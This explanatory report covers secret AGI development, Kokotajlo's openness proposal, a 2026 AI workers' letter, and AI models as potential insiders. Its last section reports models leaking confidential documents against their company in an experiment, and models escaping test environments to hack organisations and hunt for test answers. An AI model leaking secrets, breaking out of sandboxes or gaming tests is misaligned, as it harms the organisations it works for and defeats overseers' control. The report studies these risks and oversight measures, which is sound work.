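Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on it. His essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI at least as good as the best human experts at every mental task.

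Kokotajlo expects a company that builds AGI to keep it secret for months while using it to build something stronger. A few dozen people would judge whether the system was safe, and company leaders and a few officials would decide what to do with it. He once opposed openness because he thought it would make rivals race harder, but he changed his mind after concluding that they would race as hard as they could anyway, and that even well-meaning leaders would be tempted to abuse so much power.

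Under one proposal, companies would promise not to build AGI in secret. Once their models reached agreed test scores, they would publish the capabilities of their best internal systems and a safety case, meaning a detailed argument that the systems do not endanger the public. They would let employees criticise the safety case online without asking permission. At least ten thousand outside researchers could use the internal models under close monitoring, but nobody outside the companies would receive the weights.

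Niels Bohr made a similar distinction in 1944, when he wanted Roosevelt to tell Stalin that the bomb project existed without giving him the designs. Openness of this kind would help most with insiders who fear what a company might do unobserved, because it would alert courts, legislators and the press. It would help less with insiders who think a rival country needs equal power.

Kokotajlo admits that openness would let bad actors learn some things sooner. He thinks people exaggerate this risk, since China's government would probably find out by spying, just as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. That argument is weaker for smaller states and criminals, who have fewer spies. Publishing capabilities could also make a race more dangerous if it showed two rivals that they were almost level.

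One commenter on the essay objects that whoever decides what goals to give a superhuman AI will hold the power, however well informed everyone else is. Kokotajlo concedes part of this, since under his plan the same small group would still make the decisions. But people outside the group can resist a plan only if they know about it, and they would have a better chance if they learned of it before the system was finished.

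### The employees' letter of July 2026

Employees of AI companies have also tried to change policy together, as Szilard and his colleagues did in 1945. On 28 July 2026, workers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

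Szilard's petition had 70 signatures and never reached Truman. The 2026 letter was public from the start, and its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Signing was therefore much safer than defying an employer, and the government was very unlikely to miss the request. The signatories could also compare their judgement with that of colleagues at rival companies, which a secret leaker cannot do, although people in the same industry may make the same mistakes.

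The letter is mainly about losing control of AI that improves itself, and barely addresses who should hold power if the technology works as intended. It may reassure employees who worry about a reckless race, but it may be less reassuring to those who distrust the executives who signed it.

### AI models as insiders

Companies now give AI models access to email, code and confidential files, so a model could itself leak them. Anthropic tested this in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) with sixteen models from several developers. Researchers gave each model a job at a fictional company and a goal, such as serving American interests. The model then learned that the company's new direction conflicted with this goal, and an outsider who appeared to share the goal asked it for confidential documents.

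Every model leaked secrets in at least some trials, though the rates varied widely. Explicit instructions not to leak made this less common but didn't eliminate it. The situation was artificial, since the researchers had made leaking look like the obvious way to serve the goal, and a model might have treated the scenario as a story. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

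Since then, models have broken out of real test environments. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for the answers to a test, and nobody had told them to break in. They were active on the internet for several days before OpenAI realised. The Center for AI Safety reports that Anthropic then checked its own records and found that Claude models had hacked into three organisations from supposedly sealed environments. None of these models is known to have leaked its developer's secrets to restore a balance of power, but the incidents make it harder to dismiss the 2025 experiment as something that could happen only in a laboratory.

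AI developers can use access limits, human approval and logging with models too. They can also monitor a model far more closely than they could decently monitor an employee. But a model can work much faster than the people checking it, and thousands of copies may be running at once. If the model wrongly concludes that a certain kind of leak is justified, every copy in a similar situation may reach the same conclusion.

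Anthropic also tries to shape its models' values. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and values Anthropic intends the model to have. It asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Like Forethought's report on coups, the constitution argues that people who seize power have always needed "many hands", and it asks Claude to think of itself as one of those hands.

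Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks it to respond to wrongdoing by raising concerns or declining a task, and for now to rule out reporting it to outsiders without permission. Anthropic explains that Claude often has limited context, may be the target of deliberate deception, and could repeat an error across many conversations. A human insider has much the same reasons to hesitate before leaking. The drawback of the restriction is that a model that discovered a real plot could refuse to take part but could not warn anyone outside.

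The constitution also says that if Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, it should stop helping and become passive, without deceiving the thieves or trying to escape. Training does not guarantee this behavior, and the thieves could fine-tune the model to obey them.
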